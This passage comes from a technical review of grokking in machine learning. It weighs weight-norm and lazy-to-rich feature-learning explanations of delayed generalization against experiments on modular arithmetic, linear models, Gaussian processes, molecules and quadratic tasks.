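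This is a cleaner case than thresholded regression, although what the model has to learn is very simple. It also depends on the two groups being almost perfectly separated along the useful axis. When Beck and colleagues let the groups spread out more, test accuracy still rose late, but it levelled off below 100%.

Beck and colleagues see a common pattern in the two linear models. Linear regression generalizes fully when r is below 1 and fails above it, and logistic regression has the same kind of boundary at r = 1/2. In both models, the delay grows without limit as r approaches the boundary from below. They conjecture that grokking generally happens near such critical points, where the generalizing solution is only slightly favoured over the overfitting one, but say they can't prove this for other settings. The conjecture fits the steep increase in delay that Power and colleagues found in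 arithmetic as the training set shrank.

A delay can also occur away from any such boundary. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a linear classifier trained on two classes separated by a fixed gap. The correct decision boundary passes through the origin, so the bias should be zero. As training continues, the points nearest the decision boundary come to dominate the gradient. If one class has many more of these points than the other, they pull the bias away from zero.

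The bias settles at a finite value while the other weights grow with the logarithm of time, so its influence on the boundary fades very slowly and test accuracy recovers at the same pace. The delay comes from an imbalance in the training data and doesn't require weight decay or large starting weights. However, Vedantam and colleagues define generalization time as the point after which test accuracy stays close to its maximum. That definition can include late gains by a classifier that was already good, which fail the second criterion.

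### Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, looked for grokking in several other kinds of model. One was a linear regression trained on two points, and they sorted its predictions into two classes by sign. Each input consisted of a number x and three distractions: x², x³ and sin(100x). They gave x a starting weight of 0.0005 and each distraction a starting weight of 0.9.

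Validation accuracy was well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). It was close to training accuracy by around epoch 2,000, but did not reach 100% in every run. Without weight decay, the model did not grok, as we would expect from the ridge analysis, since two examples can't determine four weights. Miller and colleagues say they needed this unusual starting point for a clear result, so the experiment is evidence that grokking is possible in such a model, but not that it is common.

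A Gaussian process is even less like a neural network. It has no layers and predicts the value at a new input from the values at the training inputs, giving more weight to those most similar to the new one. In the simplest version, training adjusts only two settings: the lengthscale, which determines how quickly similarity falls off with distance, and the amplitude, which determines how much the predictions can vary.

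Miller and colleagues report delayed generalization in three experiments with Gaussian processes. In the first, a simple classification task, final validation accuracy was high but below 100%. In the second, a parity task, the model had to tell whether the number of 1s among three digits was odd or even, with 37 columns of random numbers added as distractions. When they removed the complexity penalty from the training objective, neither model grokked.

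The third experiment was true regression, on a sine wave, with training started from three combinations of lengthscale and amplitude. The model grokked only when it started with a good fit to the data and high complexity. It did not grok when it started with a poor fit and low complexity, or with a good fit and low complexity.

Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, showed a similar pattern. On another parity task, their error fell first and their complexity later, and they grokked while complexity was falling fastest. When a starting point led to a longer delay before grokking, the network also stayed accurate but complex for longer.

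Miller and colleagues propose one mechanism for all of these cases. In their account, a model trained from the usual starting points first finds a complex solution that fits the data, because it is easier to reach than a simple one. The complexity penalty then moves the model slowly towards the simple solution, which generalizes better. Ridge regression is a special case in which complexity means the norm of the weights.

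The evidence is weakest for Gaussian process classification. Training changes both the model's predictions and the standard the complexity penalty compares them to, so Miller and colleagues acknowledge that complexity scores from different times may not be comparable. The proposal also can't explain every linear case, because Levi and colleagues' regression and Beck and colleagues' classifier grok without any penalty. In those models, gradient descent on the training data eventually reaches the generalizing solution, but very slowly.

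Irrelevant inputs seem to lengthen the delay under either account. Miller and colleagues added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six small arithmetic tasks and trained an ordinary neural network on them. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits. They suggest that the extra inputs add many complex solutions but no simple ones. The linear theory also predicts a longer delay, because adding dimensions without more examples raises r.

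### Molecules

The cases so far use artificial data. Liu and colleagues also looked for grokking in QM9, a database of small molecules and their properties. They trained a graph convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms, to predict polarizability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons.

As with digits and film reviews, they used little data and large starting weights. With 200 training molecules and α = 3, the test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000. The network did not grok with default starting weights. Their theory rules out grokking here with larger training sets, for the same reason as with the full set of film reviews.

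This is one of the better regression cases in one respect, because the delay appears in the loss and doesn't depend on an error threshold. But it covers only one property, in a setup designed to produce a delay. To judge whether the final predictions were good, not just improved, we would also need to compare the remaining error with the spread of polarizability among the molecules.

Liu and colleagues used no weight decay here, so the slow erasure described by the ridge analysis can't be the cause in its simple form. They infer that something in the training process itself must have favoured solutions that generalize. Alternatively, the large starting weights may have left errors in directions that the 200 molecules constrained only weakly, which training corrects slowly. Tracking the network's errors along each direction during training, as Levi and colleagues did for the linear model,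 could distinguish between these explanations.

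## Does the size of the weights explain the delay?

The size of a network's weights explains much of the delay when the network first fits its data with large weights, which weight decay then slowly shrinks. It can't explain every case, because some networks grok without weight decay, even while their weights grow. Experiments also count against the simplest version of the theory, in which a network generalizes once its weight norm falls to a critical value.

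### The LU mechanism

The simplest version comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained networks at many fixed values of the weight norm w, as they had for digits. For each value, they recorded the lowest training loss the network could reach and its test loss.

The training loss, plotted against the weight norm w, is shaped like an L. It is high when w is too small for the network to fit the data, and close to zero for every larger w. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near some norm w_c. Liu and colleagues therefore call their explanation the LU mechanism. They describe the U shape as common in experiments, not as a mathematical necessity. A network with a norm well above w_c can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new examples.

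According to the theory, a network that starts with a norm w₀ above w_c groks as follows:

1. Gradient descent quickly moves the network to nearby weights that fit the training data. Its norm is still well above w_c.
2. The training gradient is now almost zero, so weight decay causes most of the remaining change. It shrinks the norm by a fraction ηλ at each step, and after t steps the norm is about w₀ exp(−ηλt).
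3. The network generalizes when its norm reaches w_c, which takes

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ) steps.

Suppose w₀ is twice w_c and the learning rate η is 0.0003. The network then takes about 77,000 steps to generalize with a weight decay λ of 0.03, and about 2,300 with λ = 1. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that weight decay acts directly on the weights, separately from the gradient step.

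Liu and colleagues tested the theory with a teacher and a student network of the same shape, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The student was trained on 100 of the teacher's outputs. Its test loss was lowest at roughly the default starting norm (α = 1), and its training loss was close to zero at that norm and above. A student that started at half the default norm (α = 0.5) generalized quickly with any amount of weight decay. At twice the default norm (α = 2), the student did not generalize without weight decay, generalized late with a weight decay of λ = 0.03, and generalized much sooner with λ = 1.

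Between those two values of λ, the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not change, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ, as the formula predicts. The error threshold that defines accuracy here would not by itself produce this relationship.

Generalization time was also inversely proportional to λ for a transformer learning modular addition, over roughly a hundredfold range of λ. For handwritten digits with α = 9, this held for λ between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, so something besides weight decay must have helped.

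The formula also gives a reasonable estimate for film reviews, where the network started at α = 6 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. If weight decay acted directly on the weights, the norm would take about 1,800 steps to fall to its default value. Test accuracy began to rise around step 1,000.

An inverse relationship between the delay and λ is weaker evidence for a critical norm than it may seem, because other theories predict it too. In ridge regression, for example, the same relationship holds without any particular norm at which the model suddenly generalizes.

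### Why arithmetic groks from ordinary starting weights

Liu and colleagues say grokking is uncommon in ordinary training because default starting weights are usually no larger than w_c. However, networks trained on modular arithmetic do grok from default weights. To account for this, Liu and colleagues propose that w_c depends on how the network encodes its inputs.

With an orderly encoding of p numbers, the rest of the network can work from the sum, so it has to distinguish roughly p cases. With a random encoding, it has to learn roughly p² separate pairs, which takes larger weights. A weight norm that suits the random encoding at the start of training is therefore too large for the orderly encoding that generalizes.

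In a simplified model of addition, they track the weight norm and the messiness of the encoding. After the network has fit its data, the norm shrinks while the encoding hardly changes. Eventually the weights become so small that the training loss starts to rise. The training gradient then opposes any further shrinking, and the network moves along the boundary between low and high training loss, towards more orderly encodings. The total time is

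t = (d + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

where d is the distance the norm has to fall on a logarithmic scale, h is how much the encoding has to improve, and θ is the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. A smaller training set makes the boundary steeper, which lengthens the delay. In their model, the boundary led to the generalizing solution with 45 or 55 training examples but not with 25 or 35. This accounts for both the critical data size and the longer delays just above it.

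A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 behaved broadly as this account predicts. Its weight norm rose, peaked while the network was overfitting, and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized.

### Predicting the delay

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, from March 2026, gives a more general version of the formula:

delay ≈ ln(V_fit/V_gen) / c

V_fit is the squared weight norm when the network has just fit its training data, V_gen is the squared norm after it generalizes, and c is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step. If only weight decay changes the norm, c is 2ηλ, and the law reduces to Liu and colleagues' formula with the norm at fitting in place of w₀.

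The paper proves that the delay lies between constant multiples of this expression. However, the proof assumes that the test loss stays high until the norm falls to its final level, which is much of what a norm theory needs to establish. The paper's proof that grokking requires V_fit to be larger than V_gen has the same weakness, since it only rules out delays that arise through the proposed mechanism.

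The experiments consisted of 293 training runs, most of them one-layer transformers learning modular addition. In ten runs with modulus 97, a learning rate (η) of 0.001 and weight decay (λ) of 1, the networks usually fit the training set by step 800 and generalized around step 1,840. The squared norm of the weights fell from about 3,700 to about 300. The law predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000. These are weak cases of grokking, because generalization took only about twice as long as fitting.

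The paper measured c at 0.0014 and attributes the excess over ηλ, which was 0.001, to the optimizer. But weight decay at that rate shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, which shrinks the squared norm by about 0.2%. The measured rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, so the training gradient was probably counteracting some of the decay.

The best support for this explanation comes from varying the weight decay, λ. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the delay from about 12,100 steps to about 1,000, close to the tenfold reduction expected if the delay is inversely proportional to λ. At λ = 2, however, only three of ten networks generalized, and at λ = 5 none did. With such strong decay, the networks could no longer reach a memorizing solution with large weights. Plain gradient descent failed even at λ = 1, because weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero before the network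 had fit its data. AdamW, the optimizer in the other runs, adapts the step size for each weight and avoided this problem.

The other tests are less favourable than the paper suggests:

- **Learning rate.** Cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, made generalization about 120 times later. The paper suggests that the learning rate also changes the norm at fitting. But since the norms enter only through a logarithm, they would have to differ enormously to explain a further factor of six. Slower fitting may account for part of it.
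- **Size of the table.** Over 49 runs with seven moduli, the predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.91. The networks always trained on half of the table, so a larger modulus also meant more training data, which shortens the delay by itself.
- **Multiplication.** All 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked. For modulus 97, putting the paper's average norms and contraction rate into the law gives about 2,050 steps, but the actual delay was 3,320. For modulus 53, the law gives about half the actual delay. For addition modulo 97, the law overestimates the delay instead, so no single constant fits both tasks.

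The paper also proposes using the law to forecast when a network will generalize. Across 60 runs with the same settings, the forecasts were off by 34.6% on average and nearly always overestimated the delay. The actual delays typically differed from their mean by only about 19%, so guessing the average of a few earlier runs would have been more accurate.

### What happens when the norm can't fall?

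If a network generalizes because its norm has fallen to w_c, holding the norm above w_c should prevent grokking. Liu and colleagues held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times its default starting value, and the delay almost disappeared. However, this changed two things at once, since the network started with smaller weights and its norm could not grow while it was fitting the data. The result is consistent with the theory, but a better test would hold the norm at several levels, including high ones.

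In June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues ran that test in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition without constraining the norm. For a given task and weight decay, the norm at which the networks generalized varied by only 1–2% as the share of the addition table used for training went from 30% to 65%. With λ = 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalize sevenfold but left this norm almost unchanged.

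This looks like strong evidence for a critical norm. They then repeated the training for modulus 59 with one change. Once a network had memorized its training set, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen level. The table shows how long the networks took to generalize with η = 0.001.

| Norm held at, relative to the norm at which unconstrained networks generalized | Median steps to generalize |
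|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at every level without any fall in the norm, so a high norm slowed grokking but did not prevent it. If ρ is the relative norm in the first column, the time to generalize was roughly proportional to exp(7.6ρ) for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, which means the time doubled with each increase of about 0.09 in ρ. Above that range, the time grew more slowly with ρ. The learning rate mattered less. Increasing it eightfold shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

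This counts against a strict critical norm. It also contradicts the step in the March paper's proof where the test loss stays high until the norm has fallen. Truong and colleagues, an overlapping team, present the two laws as complementary, one for a norm that is free to shrink and one for a norm that is not. Part of the rising right-hand side of Liu and colleagues' U may come from stopping training too early. None of the networks held at 1.30 generalized within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues say that when they used a shorter limit, they had themselves mistaken this failure to generalize for prevention.

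Rescaling the weights once had little effect. The norm soon returned to its usual course, and the time to generalize changed by no more than about 15%. Starting with a low norm and then training without constraining it didn't speed up grokking either. The delay depended on the norm during the long period after memorization.

The exponential law held with a similar exponent for four moduli between 41 and 71. It also held for a small transformer without layer normalization (rescaling a layer's outputs to a standard size), but the exponent was about twice as large. With layer normalization, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the time to generalize by at most a factor of about two. Layer normalization stops much of the weight norm from affecting the network's output, so total norm is a poor guide to when a normalized network will generalize.

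The two papers also disagree about sparse parity, a task in which only a few of the input bits matter. The March paper found no delay in any of 15 runs, and the norm rose after the networks fit their data, as its theory requires for a task without grokking. Truong and colleagues found grokking, at a norm that depended on weight decay and the amount of data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay. In modular addition, by contrast, holding the norm high produced slow, high-norm states that no amount of weight decay reproduced.

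### Drifting towards smaller weights

A version of the theory without a critical norm looks at the whole set of weights that fit the training data. Under very weak weight decay, as Boursier and colleagues proved, a network that has fit its data moves slowly along this set. The movement follows

dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ, where τ = λt

Here t is training time, and P(θ) keeps only the part of a vector that points along the set of solutions. The vector −θ points towards zero, so training reduces the norm of the weights as fast as possible while still fitting the data. Halving λ doubles the time this takes. The weights stop moving when no small change along the set would reduce the norm further, though a solution with a smaller norm may exist elsewhere in the set.

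*The Geometry of Grokking* reaches nearly the same conclusion for squared error and explains why the training loss doesn't interfere. Close to the set of solutions, the gradient of the training loss is almost at right angles to the set, so it can push the network back onto the set but can hardly move the network along it. Weight decay is therefore the only force that changes which solution the network has. In small networks learning modular addition, the weight updates matched the predicted direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

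The paper's most informative experiment replaced ordinary training with a simulation of this process in a two-layer network. At every step, the second layer took the smallest weights that fit the training answers exactly, so the training loss was always zero. The first layer's weights W₁ changed to reduce

R(W₁) = λ‖W₁‖² + λ tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

where H contains the outputs of the hidden neurons and Y the correct answers. The first term is the squared norm of the first layer, and the second is the squared norm of the second layer, both multiplied by λ.

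On addition modulo 37, with 70% of the table used for training, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The network's representations of the numbers came to lie on circles, as they do in ordinary training on this task. Reducing the norm can therefore produce both the delay and the generalizing solution without a falling training loss. But the second layer was always at its optimum, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how long ordinary training should take.

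Boursier and colleagues also demonstrated the drift on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers. They trained a model on half the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same three patterns. The model was a product of two smaller matrices and could represent ranks up to 10.

The model fit the known entries by about time 1, using large contributions from all ten patterns. At around time 100, all but three of these contributions began to fade, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the correct matrix. Weight decay led to a good solution because, in this model, keeping the weights of the two factors small favours a product of low rank, and the correct matrix had low rank.

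Neither proof shows that smaller weights will generalize better. The proofs also assume smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks, although both papers report similar behaviour in them. More importantly, the proofs don't cover classification with cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by increasing its weights, so without weight decay it never settles on a solution that it could later drift away from.

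### Grokking while the weights grow

Cases in which the weight norm rises are the hardest for any theory based on shrinking weights to explain. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* reports two. In one, a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the addition table by plain gradient descent. In the other, a two-layer network learned a quadratic function. Both networks were trained without weight decay, and both generalized late and had a higher weight norm afterwards than at the start. Golechha's digit network also grokked while its norm rose, without any penalty on large weights.

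The LU mechanism can still apply without weight decay if some other part of training shrinks the weights, as Liu and colleagues suppose happened with molecules. That can't be what happened in the quadratic example, because the weight norm rises. The example also conflicts with Boursier and colleagues' remark that, to their knowledge, regression can't grok without weight decay, as does the linear regression that Levi and colleagues analysed.

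*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* also shows that grokking can depend on something other than the size of the weights, even in Liu and colleagues' own experiments. Multiplying the networks' output by a small factor, without changing the size of the starting weights, removed the delay from the digit and teacher–student experiments. A large factor lengthened the delay in the teacher–student experiments. Large starting weights may therefore matter because they enlarge the output and slow the learning of features, not because the network has to shrink them.

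Networks can also grok under penalties other than weight decay. Notsawo and co-authors showed this in 2025 for regularizers that favour sparse weights (mostly zeros) or low-rank weight matrices, as Truong and colleagues describe. The ordinary weight norm often grew while these networks generalized. Truong and colleagues also cite Minegishi and co-authors, who found that a suitable sparse part of a network generalized faster than a full network with the same norm, so the norm alone doesn't determine the delay.

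These results are easier to reconcile with the drift theory than with a critical norm. A weak penalty of any kind could slowly move a network among solutions that fit its data, towards those the penalty favours. If the task has a sparse or low-rank answer, a penalty that favours sparsity or low rank may lead there more directly than ordinary weight decay. However, Boursier and colleagues' proof covers only the squared norm, so this extension is plausible but not established.

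### Which versions of the theory survive?

Even on modular addition, networks that train for long enough generalize at weight norms well above the supposed threshold, so they don't have to reach a particular norm first. The norm at which unconstrained networks generalize still usefully describes a given setup, but it changes with weight decay and the size of the task.

The case is stronger that the weight norm affects the speed of grokking. In small networks without normalization, a higher norm after memorization can greatly lengthen the delay. Truong and colleagues' intervention is good evidence that the higher norm causes the longer delay, at least on modular addition. It doesn't show how, because a larger norm also changes the scale of the network's output.

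The drift theory is the strongest version of the weight-size explanation for networks that fit their data and then continue to change mainly through weight decay. It explains why the delay is often inversely proportional to λ, and the modular addition simulation shows that drift can lead a network to a general rule. But the theory applies only when training includes weight decay and the solutions that weight decay favours generalize. The original division run, the digit run without weight decay and the molecule experiment do not meet both conditions, so their delays need another explanation.

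## Does late feature learning explain the delay?

Late feature learning explains the delay well in networks that can fit their training data before their internal features have changed much. In several such networks, researchers removed or lengthened the delay by adjusting only how fast the features could change. The explanation is incomplete because linear models grok without learning any features, and at least one transformer that groks stops behaving like a linear model early in training.

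### Lazy training

A network's features are the quantities it computes from an input on the way to an answer. In lazy training, the network learns how to combine its random initial features but barely changes them. In rich training, also called feature learning, it changes the features to suit the task.

In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that a linear approximation describes the network:

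f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights and w is the vector of current ones. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how sensitive the output for input x is to a small change in each weight, and its entries act as fixed features of x. The output can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so lazy training with squared error amounts to linear regression on these features.

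The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are to such a network:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. A lazy network therefore generalizes from each training example to the inputs that are similar to it under K, which is set by the random starting weights. As in linear regression, the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and the others slowly, but here the eigenvalues are those of the NTK.

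Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that grokking is a transition from the lazy regime to the rich one. On their account, the network first fits its training data with its initial features, which are poorly suited to the task, and learns useful features only later. Grokking therefore requires enough training data for the network to generalize eventually, but not so much that the test loss falls along with the training loss.

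### A quadratic example

To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues chose a task simple enough to analyse. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is

y = ½(β·x)²

where β is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network has N hidden neurons, each with its own list of weights wᵢ:

f(x) = (s/N) Σᵢ [wᵢ·x + (ε/2)(wᵢ·x)²]

The output scale s multiplies the whole output. The constant ε sets the strength of each neuron's quadratic part, and so determines how well the initial features suit a quadratic target. Training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay.

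At the start of training, the NTK of a wide network of this kind has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions of x and 2ε²/D² for the quadratic functions the task requires. (The paper's main text gives the second value as 2ε/D², but the derivation in its appendix gives 2ε²/D².) With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, a lazy network would learn linear patterns 200 times as fast as quadratic ones.

The number of examples a kernel method needs to learn a pattern is roughly one divided by the pattern's eigenvalue. For the quadratic target, that is D²/(2ε²), or about 20,000 in this example. (With the main text's eigenvalue, it would be D²/(2ε).) The D² arises because a general quadratic function of D variables has about D²/2 coefficients, and the initial kernel is not biased toward the direction β, so the method has to learn nearly all of them from the data.

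The actual target depends on only the D numbers in β, so a network that can turn its weights towards β needs far fewer examples, roughly in proportion to D. Grokking can occur when there are enough examples for this feature-learning network to succeed but too few for a lazy one. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the network never generalized with 50 examples and grokked with 120. With 500, its test loss fell along with its training loss.

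They could also see what went wrong before the network generalized. Let w̄ be the average of the neurons' weight vectors, and M the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, which records the directions in which the weights point. The test loss then splits exactly into three parts:

test loss = ¼[(|β|² − sε Tr M)/D]² + ‖sεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + s²|w̄|²/D

The first part is the error in the overall size of the quadratic function (Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries). The second measures how badly the weights line up with β. The third comes from any linear function the network has learned, all of which is error because the target has no linear part.

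In a run that grokked, the third part rose first. A linear function can partly fit a small training set by chance, and the initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, so the test loss rose while the training loss fell. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to align with β, the linear part shrank and the test loss came down. The features therefore improved as the test loss fell, but this timing doesn't prove that the change in features caused the drop.

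### Changing the speed of feature learning

Varying the output scale s allows a causal test. When s is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output enough to fit the training data, so the features hardly change, whereas the weights have to move much further when s is small. Kumar and colleagues also divided the learning rate by s², so the output initially changed at the same speed in every run.

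On the quadratic task, a larger s lengthened the delay and a small enough s removed it. With a very large s, the final test loss was high because the network stayed close to the lazy solution. On MNIST with enlarged starting weights, setting s to 0.0001 removed the delay.

The same intervention worked in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition, with cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer. The delay almost vanished when the output scale s was 0.15. With s = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising s to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay forces the NTK to change and so pushes the network out of the lazy regime.

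The teacher–student experiments provide much weaker support, because the delay in them depends on the error threshold. The training and test losses moved together throughout, and Kumar and colleagues call the apparent grokking on this task a mirage.

Large starting weights also make a network lazy. In a two-layer network, multiplying them by σ has much the same effect as multiplying the output by σ². In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on the quadratic task, the product sσ² largely determined both the final test loss and how far the weights moved relative to their starting size.

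*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) varied only the starting weights and found a smooth change from steady learning to grokking. It counted a run as grokking if the delay was longer than the time needed to fit the training set. By that rule, grokking began at a weight multiplier of about 3 on data from the Ising model of magnetism, but at 0.4 on modular addition. The networks that grokked learned the same features as those that learned steadily, but encoded them differently. This fits the idea that laziness affects when a network learns features more than which features it learns.

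### Changing the task

Kumar and colleagues also kept s fixed and varied how well the initial features suited the task. A general measure of this is the kernel alignment,

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖ ‖y‖²)

where K₀ is the table of initial NTK values for every pair of inputs and y is the list of correct answers. The alignment is high when inputs that the network treats as similar have similar answers.

On the quadratic task, a smaller ε gave worse alignment and a longer delay. It also gave a lower final test loss, apparently because a network with poor initial features had to learn better ones. In another experiment, adding a small part of the known solution to the starting weights removed the early rise in test loss.

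In a more general test, Kumar and colleagues used labels with no meaning. They generated random inputs, computed K₀ and used one of its eigenvectors as the labels. With the top eigenvector, alignment was high and the training and test losses fell together. The network grokked with the 70th eigenvector and never generalized with the 100th. The inputs and the output scale were the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the labels. With more data, the network could learn harder labels, and with enough data the delay for a given eigenvector disappeared.

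### How long does the lazy phase last?

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), unlike Kumar and colleagues, derived the length of the delay for networks with large starting weights and a small amount of weight decay. Their proof, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, covers smooth homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c.

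The network starts from weights α·θ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed starting point at which the output is zero and α is large. Its training then proceeds as follows:

1. The network fits its data by turning its weights very slightly. Because the weights are large, even a slight turn changes the output a lot.
2. Weight decay shrinks the weights to about α exp(−λt)·θ₀ after time t. They keep almost the same direction, so the network still gives the answers of a kernel method with the initial NTK.
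3. When α exp(−λt) is no longer large, a slight turn is not enough to fit the data. The network leaves the lazy regime at about

t ≈ (log α)/λ

For very large α, Lyu and colleagues prove that the network still matches the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ, for any constant c between 0 and 1. By (1 + c)(log α)/λ, it nearly satisfies conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for a solution with the smallest norm (or, in classification, the largest margin relative to its norm). Since c can be very small, the transition is short compared with the wait before it.

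This is Liu and colleagues' formula for the time weight decay takes to shrink the norm to a critical value, apart from the learning rate, which converts time into steps. Lyu and colleagues interpret it differently. They point out that rescaling all the weights in a homogeneous network leaves every classification unchanged, so a critical norm can't be the norm at which the right classifier first becomes available. In their theory, the norm matters because a large one keeps the network lazy. This also helps explain Truong and colleagues' finding that holding the norm high slows grokking without preventing it, since a network of finite size is never completely lazy.

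One of their examples is a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries known. During the lazy phase, the model fits the known entries and, in theory, fills in zero for the others, except where symmetry gives the answer. Later training favours low-rank solutions, and a multiplication table has rank 1. In their experiment, the training loss became very low after about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. With their settings (α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1), the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is reasonable for a theorem about the limit of very large α.

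The same theory explains misgrokking, in which a network generalizes first and fails later. If the lazy solution suits the data and the later one doesn't, the network generalizes worse after leaving the lazy regime, so learning new features doesn't necessarily improve generalization.

### Can a lazy network learn modular addition?

There is reason to expect the lazy phase to fail on modular addition. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a large class of kernel methods, including the NTK of an ordinary randomly initialized network, can't learn the task well from a small share of the addition table.

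Their proof relies on the symbols being arbitrary. Before training, nothing distinguishes the symbol for 13 from the symbol for 58, so a lazy network must do as well, on average, on every shuffled version of the addition table as on the real one. But a kernel method's answers are combinations of n fixed functions, one for each training example. When n is small, these combinations can't come close to all the shuffled tables at once. If the training set contains less than a certain constant fraction of the table, the expected squared error is at least half that of always answering zero. They also showed that a two-layer network of moderate width can fit its training data perfectly in the lazy regime, so the theory covers both the early success on training data and the failure on new data.

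Networks that learn features can do much better. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can generalize from roughly p^(5/3) of the p² pairs in the table, ignoring logarithmic factors, provided it fits its training data with a large margin relative to its largest weight. They did not prove that gradient descent finds such a solution, but in their experiments it found one with very weak regularization.

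As predicted, the NTK in their two-layer networks barely changed until the networks had fit the training data, then changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training.

The theorem concerns squared error, but a network can have a large squared error and still rank the correct answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues say that a similar limit on classification accuracy remains unproven. The constant fraction is also unspecified, so the theorem may not rule out lazy generalization in the many grokking experiments that train on 30–50% of the table.

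*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a similar change occurs in a different task. The data form clusters arranged so that no straight boundary can separate the two classes, and some training labels are wrong. The network first fits all the labels, including the wrong ones, but does no better than chance on new data. Later it becomes nearly optimal on new data while still fitting the wrong labels. The proof doesn't by itself establish a long delay between the two stages.

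### A kernel method that learns features

If feature learning is what matters, grokking shouldn't require a neural network. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found it in recursive feature machines, a kernel method that learns features without training a network by gradient descent. The method repeats two steps:

1. Fit the training data with a kernel, which measures how similar inputs are.
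2. Find the directions in which the fitted function changes most, on average, when the input changes, and adjust the kernel to give those directions more weight.

On modular arithmetic, the useful features appeared after the training loss had vanished. They were blocks in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above, as in an addition table where the numbers wrap around.

This result shows that feature learning can occur without a falling weight norm, since the method has no network weights to shrink. It also shows that a kernel method isn't necessarily lazy, because it can generalize late if its kernel adapts to the task. It doesn't establish how long a neural network should take to make the same change.

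### What changes the features after the data are fitted?

Once a network has fit its training data, the gradient is close to zero, so it isn't obvious why its features should keep changing. Two recent theories attribute the change to the small error that weight decay leaves behind.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the data using random hidden features. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, and the remaining error sends the hidden layer a gradient that contains information about the correct answers. This gradient is proportional to the weight decay coefficient λ, so λ acts as a learning rate for features. In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the addition table grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ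 = 0.

In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns on its own by climbing towards a peak of

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

Here σ(Xw) lists the neuron's outputs on the training inputs X, and Y contains the correct answers with their average subtracted. E is high when the neuron's output is strongly related to the answers. For modular addition with an odd modulus and neurons that square their input, Tian proved that E's only peaks are waves of a single frequency across the numbers, which match the circular representations that trained networks develop. In the third stage, similar neurons push each other apart, and the gradient concentrates on frequencies the network still lacks.

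This fills a gap in Kumar and colleagues' account, which does little to predict which features a network will learn. It also explains why those features generalize. For modulus M, about 2M neurons with suitable waves can reproduce the whole table, whereas storing each pair in its own neuron would take M². For modulus 71, that is 140 neurons instead of 5,041.

The peaks remain if the training set contains about M log M random pairs, so the share of the table needed falls as M grows. Tian's experiments followed this pattern. With too little or too uneven data, the peaks can correspond to memorized examples, and further feature learning doesn't help.

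Tian's theory doesn't predict how long each stage lasts, and its detailed results depend on the symmetry of tasks like modular addition. Tian also cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that an output scale above 1 speeds up grokking, but their experiments show the opposite.

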